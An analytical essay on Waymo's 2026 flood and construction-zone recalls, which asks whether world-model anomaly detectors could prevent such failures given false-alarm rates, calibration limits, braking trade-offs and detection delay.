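In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, traces the recall to one event on 20 April. An empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report.

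A second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes these events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. An update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

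The problem continued after the update. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways the following week. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the documents for a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

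### Failing to notice and failing to act

An anomaly detector is useful when the driving software has missed something strange, but adds little when the software has recognized the danger and chosen a bad response. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the June recall, makes a similar distinction between errors of perception and errors in ranking risks. This distinction applies to Waymo's recent recalls as follows.

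| Event | Reported behaviour | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water, slowed, drove on | To act |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Did not recognize the closure signs | To notice |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, missed the zone, or both | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Unclear |
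| School buses, 2025 | Stopped or began to stop, then moved off too early | To act |
| Police directing traffic, 2026 | Followed an officer's directions until something blocked the view | To remember |

The May and June filings describe 14 events, and only the six in Phoenix are clearly failures to notice. It is uncertain whether a world model would have detected even those, and nobody has published a test of this. Ramp closures are routine, so a model trained on a large fleet's recordings may have learned to predict them. If the model received the planned route and its training data contained few closures, it might instead predict an open ramp and show a large error at the signs.

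The school-bus entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An alarm about the bus would have been redundant, since the cars had already responded to it. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is now investigating whether the update for that recall failed, because most of the reported violations came after it. The same article describes the collision involving the police officer, where the software needed to keep track of a hidden person, which is a task for a latent state with memory.

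The likelihood of an event also does not determine how a car should respond to it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but the possibility that a pedestrian might step out from behind an obstruction can determine whether it is acceptable to accelerate. They propose, as a research direction, that world models represent the possible events that would change the right action. Otherwise the car may detect that the flood is unusual but have no basis for choosing between slowing and stopping.

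### What operators use world models for

Waymo uses its world model for simulation, and the model can generate scenes of flooded streets, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo announced the model in February 2026, about two months before its car drove into the water. Neither source reports whether Waymo had tested its software on a flooded 40 mph road, so the incident doesn't show that the simulation failed. In principle, simulation suits this kind of failure better than an anomaly detector does, because it tests the car's response.

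Other companies describe similar uses. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes Wayve's model as a way to simulate common and rare driving scenes from several cameras at once. Its successor, GAIA-3, is for evaluating and validating Wayve's driving software (James, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, 2025). Waabi runs its self-driving software in a simulator where other road users respond to each manoeuvre, and looks for safety-critical situations.

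The Chinese company Baidu gives a practical reason for this approach. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), each new version of Baidu's driving model needs more than 700,000 km of road tests with a human safety operator. Replaying old recordings is cheaper, but the recorded cars and pedestrians can't react when the new software behaves differently. Wang Liang, Baidu's chief research architect, calls the company's world model an "examiner" of driverless safety.

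A limited search of material from these four companies found no published results for a world model used to detect anomalies while a car is driving. The closest work is the Waymo researchers' study of surprise in two recorded events. An operator could run such a monitor without publishing results, so their absence is only weak evidence that the cars don't have one. Outsiders would also struggle to judge a monitor if a company announced one. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

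### One real alarm in a thousand

The main obstacle to using a monitor in a car is that abnormal events are rare. Suppose that a detector checks the road once a second, that one second in 100,000 is anomalous, and that the detector catches 95% of anomalous seconds and falsely flags 1% of normal ones. The 1% rate is optimistic, since ordinary traffic in DriveOddsBench left the range of generated futures far more often than that.

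In 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving, the detector raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. That is 36 false alarms an hour, and the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+1{,}000}\approx 0.095\%,$$

or about one in a thousand. Catching every anomaly would raise this only to 0.1%. To make half of all alarms real, the false-alarm rate $f$ has to satisfy

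$$0.99999\,f=0.00001\times0.95,$$

which gives about 1 in 105,000.

| Normal seconds falsely flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36 an hour | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 an hour | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.8 hours | 9% |
| 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 29 hours | 50% |
| 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 260 hours | 90% |

Each row assumes the detector still catches 95% of anomalies. In practice, raising the threshold to get from one row to the next would lower that share.

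Calibrating a detector to such low false-alarm rates is also hard. Conformal prediction needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ normal scores before it can set any threshold for a false-alarm limit $\alpha$. For a limit of 1 in 105,000, it needs about 105,000 scores, ideally from separate drives. A fleet as large as Baidu's, which has completed more than 23 million trips, could supply them with one second from each of 105,000 trips.

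Cleaning the data is harder. If one second in 100,000 is anomalous and nobody removes the anomalies, a set of this size has about a 65% chance of containing at least one. The set has so few scores for such a strict limit that the threshold is its highest score, so a single anomaly could raise it.

False alarms tend to come in bursts. An average of 36 an hour might mean one every 100 seconds, or a continuous alarm during 36 seconds of heavy spray. A detector could wait for three alarms in a row before reporting an event. If the errors were independent, this would reduce a false-alarm rate of 1% to one in a million, but errors during three successive seconds of the same spray are far from independent. Waiting would also add two seconds of delay.

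### Sorting recordings and stopping a car

A detector can be useful for searching recordings but unusable for emergency braking. Baidu drives 700,000 km to test one version of its model. At an assumed average speed of 30 km/h, this takes 84 million seconds, of which about 840 would be anomalous at the rate assumed above. If an engineer raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1 in 10,000 normal seconds, and it then catches half of the anomalies, it will flag about 8,400 normal seconds and 420 anomalous ones.

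An engineer who spends ten seconds on each of these can review them all in about 25 hours. Nearly 5% of what the engineer sees is anomalous, compared with 0.001% in a random sample. A false alarm takes ten seconds to review, and the 420 missed events may resemble ones that the detector found. The search can also use slow models and frames recorded after the event, because the results aren't needed immediately.

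In a moving car, the same threshold gives a false alarm every 2.8 hours. If each one triggered hard braking, a fleet of 4,488 cars driving ten hours a day would brake hard for no reason about 16,000 times a day. Needless braking can injure passengers and cause rear-end collisions. According to DoNews, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles for inappropriate hard braking, which sometimes led to collisions and injuries.

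Whether braking is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents when the alarm is real, $B$, how much it causes when the alarm is false, $C$, and the probability $p$ that the alarm is real. The car should brake when

$$pB>(1-p)\,C.$$

If 5% of alarms are real, braking is worthwhile only when $B$ is at least 19 times as large as $C$. If one alarm in a thousand is real, $B$ has to be about 1,000 times as large. $B$ may be that large for a child in the road, but not for a mattress beside it.

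A gentler response reduces $C$. Waymo's June update makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which does little harm if the car is wrong. Waymo also expanded the help remote staff can give a car that has entered a construction zone. But staff cannot check every alarm from the first detector. At 36 false alarms an hour and ten seconds for each, every car would take up six minutes of staff time per hour, so the company would need one person for every ten cars just to dismiss false alarms.

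### Time left to stop

A detector can compute a prediction error only after the real observation arrives, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. Gasgoo gives examples, such as a child darting across the road, in which a car has roughly a thirtieth of a second to decide. A camera that records 30 frames a second may take that long to deliver the next frame, before the detector has computed anything. The world-model monitor for the cable-plugging robot ran just over nine checks a second on a data-centre processor.

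Suppose a car is travelling at 64 km/h, the limit on the road where Waymo's car met the water, and can brake at 4 m/s² on the wet surface. Suppose also that the water first looks unusual from 50 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so an instant alarm would leave it 10 metres short of the water. With one check a second and a tenth of a second to compute the score, the alarm may come 1.1 seconds late. The car has then covered about 20 metres, and even at full braking it reaches the water at 32 km/h. More frequent checks would shorten the delay but create more chances for a false alarm.

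Detection protects people only if the car has a safe alternative and enough time to carry it out. *Towards Safe World Models* illustrates the problem with a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in carrying out commands may then leave too little time to stop, even if a monitor detects the error during that delay.

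Ma and colleagues therefore want the system to check, while running, whether its observations are recent enough, the model applies to the situation and a backup action is feasible. If uncertainty remains, they want the car to look again, wait or use the backup before it does anything irreversible. At a junction, the car can often creep forward for a better view. On a freeway, stopping in the lane creates a hazard, and the shoulder isn't always a safe alternative. On 6 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic, and the police had to block its way.
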